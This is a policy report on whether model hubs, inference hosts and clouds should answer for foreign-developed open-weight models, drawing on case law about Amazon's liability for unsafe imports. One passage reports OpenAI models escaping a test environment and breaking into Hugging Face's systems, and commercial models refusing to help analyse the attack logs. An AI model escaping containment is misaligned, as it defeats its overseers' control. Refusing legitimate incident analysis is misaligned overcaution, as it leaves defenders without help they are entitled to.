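# The Responsibility of Model Hubs and Hosting Platforms for Foreign-Developed AI Models

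## What do model hubs and hosting services do with foreign models?

A model hub is a website where developers upload AI models and anyone else can download them. The biggest is Hugging Face, a New York company, which had more than 3 million public models by 1 December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Other companies, called hosts, run models from the hub for paying customers. Many of the models in greatest demand come from Chinese developers. A court in California or a regulator in Brussels has little power over a company in Beijing, but it usually has power over the hub, and often over the host as well. This explains the interest in gatekeeping duties, which are legal duties on an intermediary to check, label, restrict, remove or answer for what others supply through it.

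How much such a duty could achieve depends on what the intermediary handles. Some of these companies hold a model's files but never see anyone use it, while others hold no files but see every question a customer types.

### A file and a service

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, even if the licence restricts how they can be used.

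The weights of most American frontier models, including the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send in requests and get answers back. The developer can therefore refuse a request, quickly change the model or close an account. A developer that has published its weights has none of these controls over copies on other people's machines and cannot recall them.

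In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stan's *American models broke into Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face wanted an AI model to read the attack logs, but the commercial US models refused because the logs contained live exploit code. Its staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. When a model runs on the user's own machines, no provider can refuse a request, whether the user is investigating an attack or carrying one out.

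### Who handles a model after its release

Hugging Face, a model hub, stores model files and gives each model a page describing it. ModelScope, run by Alibaba, does much the same in China. A hub can count downloads and see which account or internet address requested a file, but it can't see what happens to the copy afterwards. Downloading public models is free, and hubs earn money from business subscriptions and renting out computing power.

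A hub can also restrict a model in more than one way. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the case of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber trained on a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. The company's chief executive first suggested leaving the model up with more warnings but turning off its interactive demo and one-click deployment. Staff later blocked access entirely. These steps restrict new users but don't affect copies that people have already saved.

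An inference host, such as the American company Fireworks AI, loads the weights onto its own processors and sells the outputs, usually by the token (a word or part of one). Prompts and answers pass through the host's machines, so it can log or filter them, though its contracts may promise customers that it won't. It can also cut off one customer or stop serving a model altogether. Price explains much of the demand. 凤凰网 reports a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

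Large companies mostly buy models through a cloud catalogue. Microsoft Foundry offers more than 11,000 models, and Bamboo Works' *China gains ground in open AI race* describes Amazon Bedrock and Google's Model Garden as its main rivals. Cloud customers can turn on a model from the catalogue under their existing contract, with the usual billing and access controls. The catalogue's owner earns money from the usage and can delist the model, but it doesn't have to run the model itself. When Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived on Foundry in November, Microsoft (2026) said that Fireworks supplied the computing while Foundry handled "enterprise deployment and governance". A regulator asking who hosts that model would therefore be told both Microsoft and Fireworks.

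A router forwards a customer's request to one of several hosts for a fee, without holding any model weights itself. It sees the request in transit and can drop a model or a host from its list. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, by 龙, reports that the six most popular models on OpenRouter, the best-known router, all came from Chinese organisations in the summer of 2026. That ranking probably overstates Chinese models' place in the wider market. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter as a data source because its users are a limited group and its figures lean towards models that customers cannot easily get elsewhere.

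The last category is software for running models on one's own hardware, such as vLLM or LM Studio. Its makers normally don't store the weights, see the prompts or earn anything when someone runs a particular model, and they have no effective way to shut a model off. The hub keeps a little influence because the usual commands download the weights from Hugging Face by name. If Hugging Face removed a model, the command would fail for new users, but anyone with a saved copy would be unaffected.

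Which of these intermediaries matters most depends on the model's size. Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, so a duty on hosts would cover most use of them. It would not cover much of the use of Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model from August 2026 with 27 billion weights, because it fits on one well-equipped desktop computer.

### Kimi K3 from upload to product

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, introduced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. For eleven days, according to the blog Interconnected, customers could use it only through Moonshot's own platform. It was therefore a service, like any closed model, until Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, Feng (2026) called Kimi K3 the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). The files on Hugging Face totalled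 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026).

Paid hosting took three days to begin, and by 30 July Azure customers could use K3 through Fireworks on Foundry, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Amazon added it to Bedrock in September. In *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, 吕 (2026) reported that Moonshot was negotiating with several foreign clouds on the same terms, with each cloud listing the model and paying Moonshot a share based on customer usage.

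The licence allows a developer that gives its weights away to collect this money. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify and sell K3, with an exception for what it calls "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access that lets them "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A company that runs such a business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The threshold counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected called it "comically low", since almost every cloud that resells models is already over it.

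The exemptions match the types of intermediary fairly closely. No agreement is needed for a router that relays requests to other companies' hosts, a company that uses K3 internally, or one that builds it into a specific feature of a finished product. Storing the files for download, as hubs do, does not count as giving access to inference. Moonshot's requirement for an agreement therefore falls on the large hosts and clouds, which are also the companies a Western government could most easily regulate. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that customers may never see the terms. Still, a cloud that pays a foreign developer by the token knows whom it is dealing with and has some leverage to ask for documents or test results, while a hub that accepts a free upload has much less.

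The last stage is the hardest for outsiders to see. Suppose an American software firm trains K3 further on its own data and builds the result into a programming tool. This is a derivative model, one made from another by further training, compression, merging or imitation of its outputs. If the firm has no model-serving business, the licence does not require an agreement. The firm must display the name "Kimi K3" only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and this rule does not apply if the firm gets K3 through one of Moonshot's certified partners. An engineer at a bank could then be typing code into a model of Chinese origin, on American computers and under an American brand, without any on-screen notice of the model's origin. Products of roughly this kind already exist. Just Security reports that Cursor and Windsurf, two widely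 used coding tools, have integrated models from Zhipu.

### Counting foreign models

The usual measure of how far Chinese models have spread is their 41% share of downloads on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, repeated the figure on American television in August 2026, but it comes from a report of 17 March, in which Hugging Face (2026) gave it as the Chinese share for "the past year". daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. The figure covers one hub and sorts downloads by the developer's country. It does not count users, and downloads are a poor guide to use because some automated software repeatedly fetches an old model without using it.

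Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, counted downloads more strictly and got quite different results. They allowed one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China accounted for 17.1% of downloads and the United States for 15.8%. Another 57.6% went to individuals with no known affiliation and to international or online groups. Many of them repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them to run on smaller computers. The largest single "developer" in that year's data, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community account associated with LM Studio.

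Longpre and colleagues consider it valid either to count a compressed copy of a Qwen model as Chinese or not to, and they use each method for different purposes. This choice may explain part of the gap between their shares and those in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which draws on the same project. The Decoder's table gives China 44.2% and the US 27.9% for 2025, with only about a fifth going to developers without a country. The table must also use a looser count, because its 2.7 billion downloads for China exceed the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues count for the entire world over five years. All three sources put China ahead of the United States, but the size of the lead depends on the counting rule. A law that applied to models above a certain number of downloads would have to specify which rule to use.

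In the plain sense, a foreign-developed model is one whose original developer is established outside the country whose rules are under discussion. China's Kimi K3 is foreign in the United States, Meta's Llama is foreign in China, and both are foreign in South Korea. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a think tank's count of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were built on Chinese models and 35.9% on American models, which leaves about one in seven built on Korean models.

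Those 1,845 models are Korean if judged by their publishers' addresses, but most are not if judged by the origin of their weights. A rule that looks only at the publisher is easy to apply, but it would let a Chinese model become Korean or American after a few hours of further training. Tracing ancestry would close that gap, but it would also cover many small developers who may not know the full history of the models they built on. Counts of a model's descendants also vary. Hugging Face's spring report counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes ancestry harder to trace because it copies no weights. A White House official alleges that Moonshot distilled an American model to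 make K3, in which case K3 has an American parent too.

### The range of possible duties

The proposals run from very light to very heavy:

- Labelling: the intermediary states who developed a model, in which country, and from which earlier model.
- Checking: it verifies that the files are what the uploader claims, or asks for safety tests before it lists the model.
- Notice and action: it must deal with illegal material once someone reports it, without having to search beforehand.
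- Restricting: it limits who can get a model, or refuses models from particular developers or countries.
- Answering for the model: it takes on the developer's legal duties, as a deemed importer does for goods sold through its platform, or pays for the harm a model causes.

In *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es, the founder of the web software Drupal argues that distributors should answer only for provenance and file integrity, while whoever builds the product should be responsible for permissions and deployment. Just Security considers labels meaningless unless governments also publish thorough test results, and would direct standards at cloud services and coding tools.

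Nobody could test all 3 million models on Hugging Face, but testing a small fraction of them would cover a large part of the traffic. In data from Longpre and colleagues, 2,875 models account for 49.6% of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. (Hugging Face's spring report attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, which looks like a mistake, since the 2,875 are the top 200 models from each week combined.) A hub could manage a duty limited to models of that rank, but the duty would not cover a dangerous model that only a few hundred people wanted.

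## How did online marketplaces come to answer for unsafe imported goods?

Some online marketplaces already bear the heaviest of these duties, answering for products that somebody else made. When a shop orders a container of toys from China, the shop or its wholesaler is the importer, so a regulator or an injured customer has a local business to pursue. When a parent orders a single toy from a Chinese seller through a website, no local business is the importer. EU customs rules have left responsibility for such a parcel with the buyer and the carrier, so the parent is in effect importing a toy they have never seen. The marketplace has usually argued that it only connects buyer and seller.

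American judges and regulators mostly dealt with unsafe imported goods by asking whether old legal terms such as "seller" and "distributor" applied to Amazon, while European legislators wrote new duties for marketplaces.

### Whether Amazon is a seller

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. In most states, a business that sells a defective product must compensate anyone the product injures, even if the business was careful. This rule, called strict liability, covers shops as well as manufacturers, so the early lawsuits against Amazon depended on whether it was the "seller" of goods that other businesses listed on its site.

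Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar on Amazon in December 2014 from a vendor called The Furry Gang. A month later the collar's metal ring broke on a walk, and the leash sprang back and permanently blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find anyone from The Furry Gang. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc* (2019), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, held by two votes to one that Amazon was a seller and strictly liable. (The Furry Gang had posted the collar from Nevada, so the best-known case on this subject is about a vendor nobody could trace and not, as far as anyone knows, a foreign one.)

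The judges took four questions from an earlier Pennsylvania case about an auction house and a faulty tractor:

- Is the defendant the only party left for the injured person to sue?
- Would liability give it a reason to promote safety?
- Can it keep defective products out of circulation better than the consumer can?
- Can it spread the cost of injuries through its charges?

The auction house had escaped liability, but Amazon lost on all four factors. It could remove any listing or withhold a vendor's money at its sole discretion. It received customers' complaints and ratings, and vendors could write to customers only through its website. It took a commission, typically 7% to 15% of the price, and could charge riskier vendors more. An Amazon vice-president admitted that the company generally took no precautions to ensure that vendors were in good standing in the countries where they were registered.

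Judge Anthony Scirica argued in dissent that Amazon's ability to pay did not justify holding it liable. He also pointed out that Amazon did not select or generally police the goods on its site, and would have to change its business model to do so. The majority replied that Amazon had contributed to the problem by letting vendors hide from customers and never checking that they could be sued. This is a stronger argument than The Furry Gang's disappearance alone, since a landlord or bank can also be the only solvent party left. The majority limited its ruling to Amazon's role in sales of physical products and took no view on other marketplaces. It also found that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, blocked some of Oberdorf's claims.

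The full court vacated the Oberdorf ruling to rehear the case, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Amazon. In 2020 the judges asked Pennsylvania's supreme court to clarify state law, but the parties settled before it answered, so Oberdorf is a source of arguments and not a precedent.

California's courts went further, and their rulings stood. Angela Bolger, the plaintiff in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), bought a replacement laptop battery listed on Amazon by "E-Life", a trading name of the Hong Kong company Lenoge Technology. The battery exploded several months later and burned her badly. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken her payment and shipped it in an Amazon box. A state appeals court held that strict liability could apply to Amazon whatever its role was called, because that role was "pivotal in bringing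 the product here to the consumer".

That case was fairly easy because the product had passed through Amazon's warehouse. *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) involved a hoverboard that Amazon never handled. Kisha Loomis bought it as a Christmas present for her son, the vendor shipped it, and it caught fire while charging. Another California appeals court still found that Amazon could be liable, because it had placed itself between vendor and buyer. Amazon took the order and the money, controlled communication, and earned a fee on the sale.

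The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result two months later in *Amazon v. McMillan*. A toddler had suffered lasting injuries after swallowing a battery from a remote control that her family bought on Amazon. The vendor used the name "Hu Xi Jie" and could not be brought to court. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, as in *Bolger*. The Texas judges nevertheless read the state's product liability statute to cover only businesses that had at some point given up legal ownership of the product. Amazon had never owned the remote, so it did not count as a seller.

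| Case | Product | Who stored and shipped it | Could Amazon be liable as a seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberdorf (federal court, Pennsylvania law, 2019) | Dog collar | The vendor | Yes, but the full court vacated the ruling |
| Bolger (California, 2020) | Laptop battery | Amazon | Yes |
| Loomis (California, 2021) | Hoverboard | The vendor | Yes |
| McMillan (Texas, 2021) | Remote control | Amazon | No |

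The cases came out differently because judges in California looked at Amazon's influence over the sale, while judges in Texas looked at who had owned the goods. Whether Amazon had handled the goods did not decide the outcome, since it lost one case in which it had never seen the product and won another in which it had stored the product. The ownership test is predictable, and it keeps couriers and auctioneers out of lawsuits about things they merely pass along. But a marketplace writes its own contracts with vendors, so it can avoid liability under this test by arranging never to own the goods.

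### Innocent sellers and absent makers

Even a business that is clearly a seller can often get out of a lawsuit over a defective product. Many states have innocent-seller laws, which let a shop that had nothing to do with the defect pass the lawsuit on to the manufacturer. This is reasonable enough, since a hardware store didn't design the ladders it sells and only the manufacturer can fix the design.

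In Illinois, the shop files a sworn statement that identifies the manufacturer. Once the injured person has sued the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has answered or was due to answer, the judge must dismiss the strict liability claim against the shop. This rule does not protect a shop that knew of the defect, created it, or had significant control over the design or manufacture.

The injured person can ask the judge to bring the shop back into the case as a defendant if the manufacturer no longer exists, is beyond the reach of Illinois courts, cannot be served with legal papers despite proper efforts, or cannot pay. These conditions seldom matter for a ladder from Ohio, but they may well be the normal case for a phone charger from a small workshop in Shenzhen. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), whose Illinois chapter comes from the law firm Johnson & Bell, warns retailers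 and platforms that in cross-border online sales these exceptions "increasingly consume the rule".

Illinois state senator Christopher Belt's bill, *SB1671* (2025), would remove the uncertainty about liability for foreign-made products offered through online marketplaces. The seller, the marketplace and any "high-volume third-party seller" would be jointly and severally liable with the manufacturer. An injured person could then collect the full sum from any of them that could pay, and that company could try to recover money from the rest. This would apply to any product made outside the United States, even if the manufacturer was easy to sue. Goods made in Germany by a German company with a large Chicago office would be treated the same as goods from an untraceable foreign workshop.

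The bill does not settle how its new joint liability fits with the existing clause it keeps beside it, under which nothing in the section creates a new right to sue in strict liability. A marketplace would surely argue that it must first count as a seller under ordinary Illinois law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 1671* (2025) lists the bill's last action as referral to the Assignments Committee on 5 February 2025, the day it was introduced, and Chambers still described it as stalled in June 2026.

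Chambers argues that much of the liability exists without the bill, because a seller can already be held liable when the foreign manufacturer is out of reach. That applies to a marketplace only if it counts as a seller. Texas's statute also has an exception for manufacturers outside the court's jurisdiction, but the McMillan family could not use it against Amazon because the exception applies only to sellers, and Amazon did not count as one.

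Some plaintiffs try instead to sue the manufacturer in a US court. Law360's *Amazon Buy Might Tie Instant Pot Maker To Burn Suit In Wash* reports that a judge in Washington state gave two people with burns a chance to show that the court has jurisdiction over the Chinese manufacturer of the Instant Pot pressure cooker. Their argument rests on the manufacturer's dealings with Amazon, which is based in Seattle. This approach could work against a well-known brand with assets to lose and a lasting relationship with Amazon, but it would be of little use against Hu Xi Jie.

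### The recall case over 400,000 items

All these lawsuits began after somebody was hurt. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for recalls, can act earlier. It can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to warn the public about a hazardous product and offer refunds, repairs or replacements.

In July 2021 the agency opened a case against Amazon over three kinds of goods: children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules, carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm, and hair dryers that lacked the required protection against electrocution in water. Outside vendors had sold more than 418,000 of them between about 2018 and 2021. These vendors had all used Fulfilled by Amazon, a programme in which Amazon stores, packs and delivers the stock that vendors send to its warehouses. Amazon accepted that the goods were hazardous but denied being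 their distributor.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a distributor is a person, other than the manufacturer or retailer, to whom a product is "delivered or sold for purposes of distribution in commerce". Distribution includes holding goods for sale. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Concludes Amazon Is a CPSA “Distributor” of Products* (2024) describes how the commissioners applied this definition. Vendors delivered goods to Amazon so that customers could buy them, which fits the definition closely. Amazon objected that it never took title and that the vendors made the sales. The commissioners answered that the Act does not require a distributor to own the goods or sell them itself. The title argument that won in Texas in 2021 therefore failed under a differently worded statute.

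Amazon also argued that it was a "third-party logistics provider", which the Act exempts. The exemption covers a company that "solely receives, holds, or otherwise transports" products without owning them, as a warehouse or a courier does. Amazon did not meet the "solely" condition because it also decided which products could enter the programme, enforced pricing rules, took payments, ran customer support, and decided what happened to returns. Vendors could communicate with buyers only through its website.

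Amazon met the definition because it possessed the goods, and its other services disqualified it from the exemption. A marketplace that runs the whole sale but never receives the goods might not meet the definition. Arnold & Porter suggest that platforms which only connect buyers and vendors, or don't control physical products, may be treated differently. Loomis's hoverboard would have been a much harder case for the CPSC than it was for the California court.

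The commissioners ruled unanimously in July 2024. Amazon had already emailed the original buyers about a "potential" safety issue and given them Amazon credit. The CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Develop Remediation Plans to Notify Purchasers and the Public* called this inadequate. The credit gave buyers no reason to destroy or return the item, and the emails could not reach people who had received it as a gift or bought it second-hand. In the July order, the commissioners told Amazon to propose a better plan.

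The second order, in January 2025, filled in the details, which the CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies* lists. Amazon must:

- publish the recall notices on its site, email the original buyers, and put the information on their order pages;
- send one round of notices to the vendors;
- refund the full price to anyone who submits proof of having destroyed or disposed of the item;
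- keep the notices up for at least five years, and send the agency monthly progress reports for the same period.

The duty is to deal with unsafe products after they have been sold. The agency did not require Amazon to test products before sale, as Holland & Knight (2024) noted, and it did not fine Amazon for selling the unsafe ones.

Amazon sued the CPSC in a Maryland federal court in March 2025. According to CBS News, it repeated that it was a logistics provider and challenged the agency's structure as unconstitutional. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) reports that Amazon also argued that its original emails and credits were enough, that the agency could not make refunds depend on proof of destruction, and that the agency had treated other companies differently. The constitutional complaints concerned the commissioners' protection from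 dismissal and the fairness of the agency's hearing process. The two sides discussed a settlement over the winter but did not reach one.

On 24 November 2026 the court ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's complaint. The agency announced the outcome the next day without giving the judge's reasoning, and Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026) describes the court's order as sealed. It is therefore hard to say how far the ruling would reach beyond Fulfilled by Amazon. Amazon could appeal. In Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026), the company says it is reviewing its options and has already carried out many of the remedies.

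The agency brought the case more than five years ago. Few households will still have the sleepwear, and most of the children who wore it will have outgrown it.

### Europe's rules for marketplaces

The EU began by requiring someone inside its borders to answer to the authorities for a product's safety. Since July 2021, toys, electrical goods and several other kinds of product can be sold in the EU only if they have a responsible person there. The General Product Safety Regulation extended this rule to most other consumer products from 13 December 2024. The responsible person may be the manufacturer, an importer, a representative with a written mandate or, if there is nobody else, the company that stores and dispatches the goods. Whoever fills the role must keep the safety documents, show them to inspectors, report dangers and help with corrective action.

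A paid representative with a rented address can satisfy such a rule on paper. It may have no stock, little money, and little influence over a factory in Guangdong. The responsible person gives an inspector a useful contact, but the inspector still has to get the product off the market.

The same regulation sets up a notice-and-action system for marketplaces and adds some design duties. Marketplaces must register with Safety Gate, the EU's system for alerts about dangerous products, and give authorities a contact point. They have two working days to comply when an authority orders the removal of a listing, and three to deal with a safety notice from anyone else. They must design their sites so that vendors can show the manufacturer, the responsible person and any warnings. They must also tell buyers directly about recalls where they can, and suspend vendors who frequently offer unsafe products.

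Another law, the Digital Services Act, requires trader identity checks. Before a business can sell to EU consumers, the marketplace must collect its name, address, contact details, proof of identity and payment account, along with its entry in a trade register if it has one. The marketplace must then make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable, for instance by using free official databases. Small marketplaces are generally exempt. Such a check might have saved Heather Oberdorf a long search for The Furry Gang, but it would not have shown her whether the ring on the collar was safe.

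In March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on a customs reform that goes much further. According to the European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform*, sellers and platforms that arrange sales from outside the EU directly to EU consumers will count as the importers. They will have to give customs the data on each sale, pay or guarantee the charges, and make sure the goods comply with EU law. To keep out shell companies, the reform also requires them to have an establishment in the EU or use an EU-based representative that customs has already vetted.

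Companies that repeatedly ignore the customs rules face fines of 1% to 6% of the total value of the goods they imported into the EU in the previous twelve months. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulators can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A platform that had imported €5 billion of goods would face a customs fine of between €50 million and €300 million, regardless of its worldwide turnover.

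As described, the agreed rules let customs suspend or revoke a company's trusted status and mark it as high-risk. This is narrower than suspending an online platform, which Parliament's negotiator, Dirk Gotink, had spoken of. Losing trusted status would mean more inspections and slower parcels, which would hurt a business built on cheap, fast delivery, but it wouldn't shut down the company's website.

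The March deal was provisional and needed formal approval from the full Parliament and the Council before it could become law. In its original 2023 proposal, the European Commission planned to bring e-commerce into the new customs data system in 2028. A separate handling fee on each item was due to take effect by 1 November 2026. The fee is lower for goods that a seller first ships in bulk to a warehouse in the EU, because customs officers can check one container far more easily than thousands of separate parcels.

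The number of low-value parcels entering the EU explains much of the politics. Gotink put it at 5.8 billion in the year before the deal, or about 16 million a day, and no customs service can open more than a tiny fraction of them.

It is much less certain how many contain something unsafe. In 2024 Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought 19 toys on Temu and reported that none fully complied with EU rules and that 18 posed a real danger to children. It later tested more than a hundred toys from third-party sellers on ten marketplaces, and about 80% failed. The association chose the toys itself, and its members compete with these sellers. The results make it plausible that unsafe toys are common on such sites, but the 80% failure rate can't be applied to all 5.8 billion.

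The Commission has used the Digital Services Act against the platforms Gotink named. In June 2025 it made promises by AliExpress legally binding, and reached a preliminary view that AliExpress was not properly penalising vendors who repeatedly posted illegal goods. A month later it issued preliminary findings against Temu. Its test purchases had included non-compliant baby toys and small electronics, and it considered Temu's own risk assessment too general to be useful. In France, the government asked a court to suspend Shein's site after childlike sex dolls were found on sale there. The court refused in December 2025, finding suspension disproportionate because Shein had removed the items. Judges may be just as reluctant to use the strongest penalties in the new customs law.

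### The reasons for choosing the platform

The maker's absence is a recurring factor in this history, but it has rarely been enough by itself to make a platform liable. The Oberdorf majority relied on Amazon's part in hiding the vendor, and the Texas court ruled for Amazon even though that left a badly injured child's family with nobody to sue. Legislators are freer than judges to decide that somebody local must answer for a product, and to choose the platform because it is there.

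Control over the sale mattered more. Because Amazon had that control, the California courts treated it as a link in the supply chain, rather than the noticeboard it considered itself to be, and the CPSC refused to treat it as a warehouse. Marketplaces can therefore limit their liability by doing less for their vendors, which makes them look less like distributors, but it is doubtful that this would make buyers any safer.

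The ability to prevent harm is the reason that bears most directly on safety, but it is easy to overstate. Amazon could have deleted the dog collar's listing in seconds, but it could not have known that the ring was weak until somebody tested the collar or complained. The argument is much stronger when a hazard is already public. A 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, found 4,152 items on Amazon that federal agencies had declared unsafe or banned, or that had deceptive labels. Large physical retailers' policies would have kept these items off their shelves, so such screening was clearly possible.

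A marketplace also profits from hazardous items, through its commission, and it can spread the cost of injuries over millions of sales. The Oberdorf majority added that Amazon's contract already obliged vendors to reimburse it for claims. That argument isn't convincing when the vendor has disappeared, and according to Chambers, such a promise from an unreachable foreign manufacturer is worth very little. Amazon could still raise its fees, but careful vendors would then be paying for careless ones unless Amazon could tell them apart.

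The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2021), a Washington think tank, opposed marketplace liability, though it agreed that foreign sellers beyond the reach of US law were a real danger to consumers. It predicted that smaller platforms would be unable to absorb the costs and that the rest would become choosier about vendors, leaving buyers with less choice and independent sellers with higher barriers. Amazon's marketplace has stayed open to Californians since the Bolger and Loomis rulings, but Amazon is the largest company in the business and the most able to afford them.

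There is little evidence that any of this has made products safer. The clearest change has been in compensation, which helps people after an accident. From September 2021, Amazon offered to pay claims of up to $1,000 for injuries or damage from defective goods on its site, whoever had sold them, and it pressed larger vendors to carry liability insurance. The CPSC says its work has contributed to a fall in injuries from consumer products over the fifty years since its founding, but most of that period came before it brought any case against Amazon.

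Recalls remove few unsafe goods from people's homes. At a 2017 workshop, the CPSC estimated that only about 6% of recalled products already with consumers were ever returned, repaired or otherwise dealt with. Amazon may do better because it has an email address for nearly every original buyer and must offer a full refund. The monthly reports required by the January 2025 order should eventually show how many of the 400,000 items owners destroyed.

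## What do hubs and hosts check and remove today?

Model hubs mostly work under rules they wrote themselves. When GPT-4chan appeared on Hugging Face in 2022, the company had no content policy for such a case and no moderation department like those at social networks, according to Gorwa and Veale. Its chief executive intervened on the model's public discussion page three days after the upload, and the staff then worked out a response. Hugging Face now has a written policy, but it is still hard to predict which models the company will remove.

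### Rules about purpose

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, other people's private information, and material that infringes intellectual property. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, gives this list in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The policy also bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Another clause lets the company act against other kinds of content as machine learning develops, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*.

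GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, also stores some models. It bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI tools to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including how it is set up and marketed.

Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, went further in May 2025 and announced a ban on models of real people. It did so under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

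Apart from Civitai's ban, these rules mostly concern what a model is for. That suits a company with millions of files, since its staff can read a description much faster than they can test a model. A page that advertises undressing photographs of real women plainly breaks the rules, but an ordinary image editor that will undress anyone on request is a harder case, because its description may not mention sex.

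These bans apply regardless of the developer's country, so a Chinese laboratory may publish the same things on Hugging Face as a Californian one. That seems unlikely to change soon. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive promised continued support for open models "from every model builder" (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

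One Hugging Face rule may depend on the uploader's location. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* describes this as a duty on Australian users.

ModelScope, as a Chinese service, has to follow Chinese law, under which some political content that is lawful in New York is illegal.

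### Reports, warnings and removals

Hubs learn of many breaches from other people. On Hugging Face, a user who reports a model chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working, or other) and writes a description. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A report about a rude comment goes to the company's moderation team instead. A public discussion lets other users add evidence, but a woman who finds a model built from her photographs may not want to start one.

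Copyright owners have a more formal process, which starts with emailing a takedown notice. If the uploader responds with a valid objection, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action. Users who disagree with a moderation decision can complain to the company or go to a certified outside dispute-settlement body.

Hugging Face also automatically scans models for malicious code through a partnership with the security company Protect AI, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Users can see the results before they download a model. The scan is meant to catch files that would attack the user's own computer, so a model that readily helps users attack other people's computers can still pass.

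Once Hugging Face knows about a problem, its mildest response is a warning that visitors must click through. ConductAtlas points out that the warning discloses a risk but does not verify who is clicking. A stricter response is gating, which makes users accept conditions or ask for access before they can download the files. The uploader normally sets those conditions. Hugging Face can also disable access to a model, delete it, or suspend the account behind it. ConductAtlas quotes Hugging Face as saying that violations it considers clear are subject to "immediate action".

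### What came down and what stayed up

Hugging Face's best-known early dispute after the GPT-4chan episode came when it removed several models that generated singing in the voice of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder, who personally removed one of the models, gave two reasons: the terms of some underlying software prohibited use for "political purposes", and Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden's voice remained available.

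Hugging Face may have wanted to please Beijing, since China was blocking the site at the time, or it may have received a complaint about the Xi models and none about the Biden ones. Gorwa and Veale discuss the episode as a case of licence enforcement. They also describe GitHub's attempts to write rules for hacking tools and deepfake software, and Civitai's trouble with sexual images of real people.

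The biggest change since 2023 is probably Civitai's ban on models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, had counted almost 35,000 of these models available for download, most of them on Civitai. As the ban approached, Civitai users organised on Discord to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's rules have become more detailed since 2023, but its decisions are still inconsistent. When a reporter sent it a set of models for making pornographic images of celebrities, it removed some and left others up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

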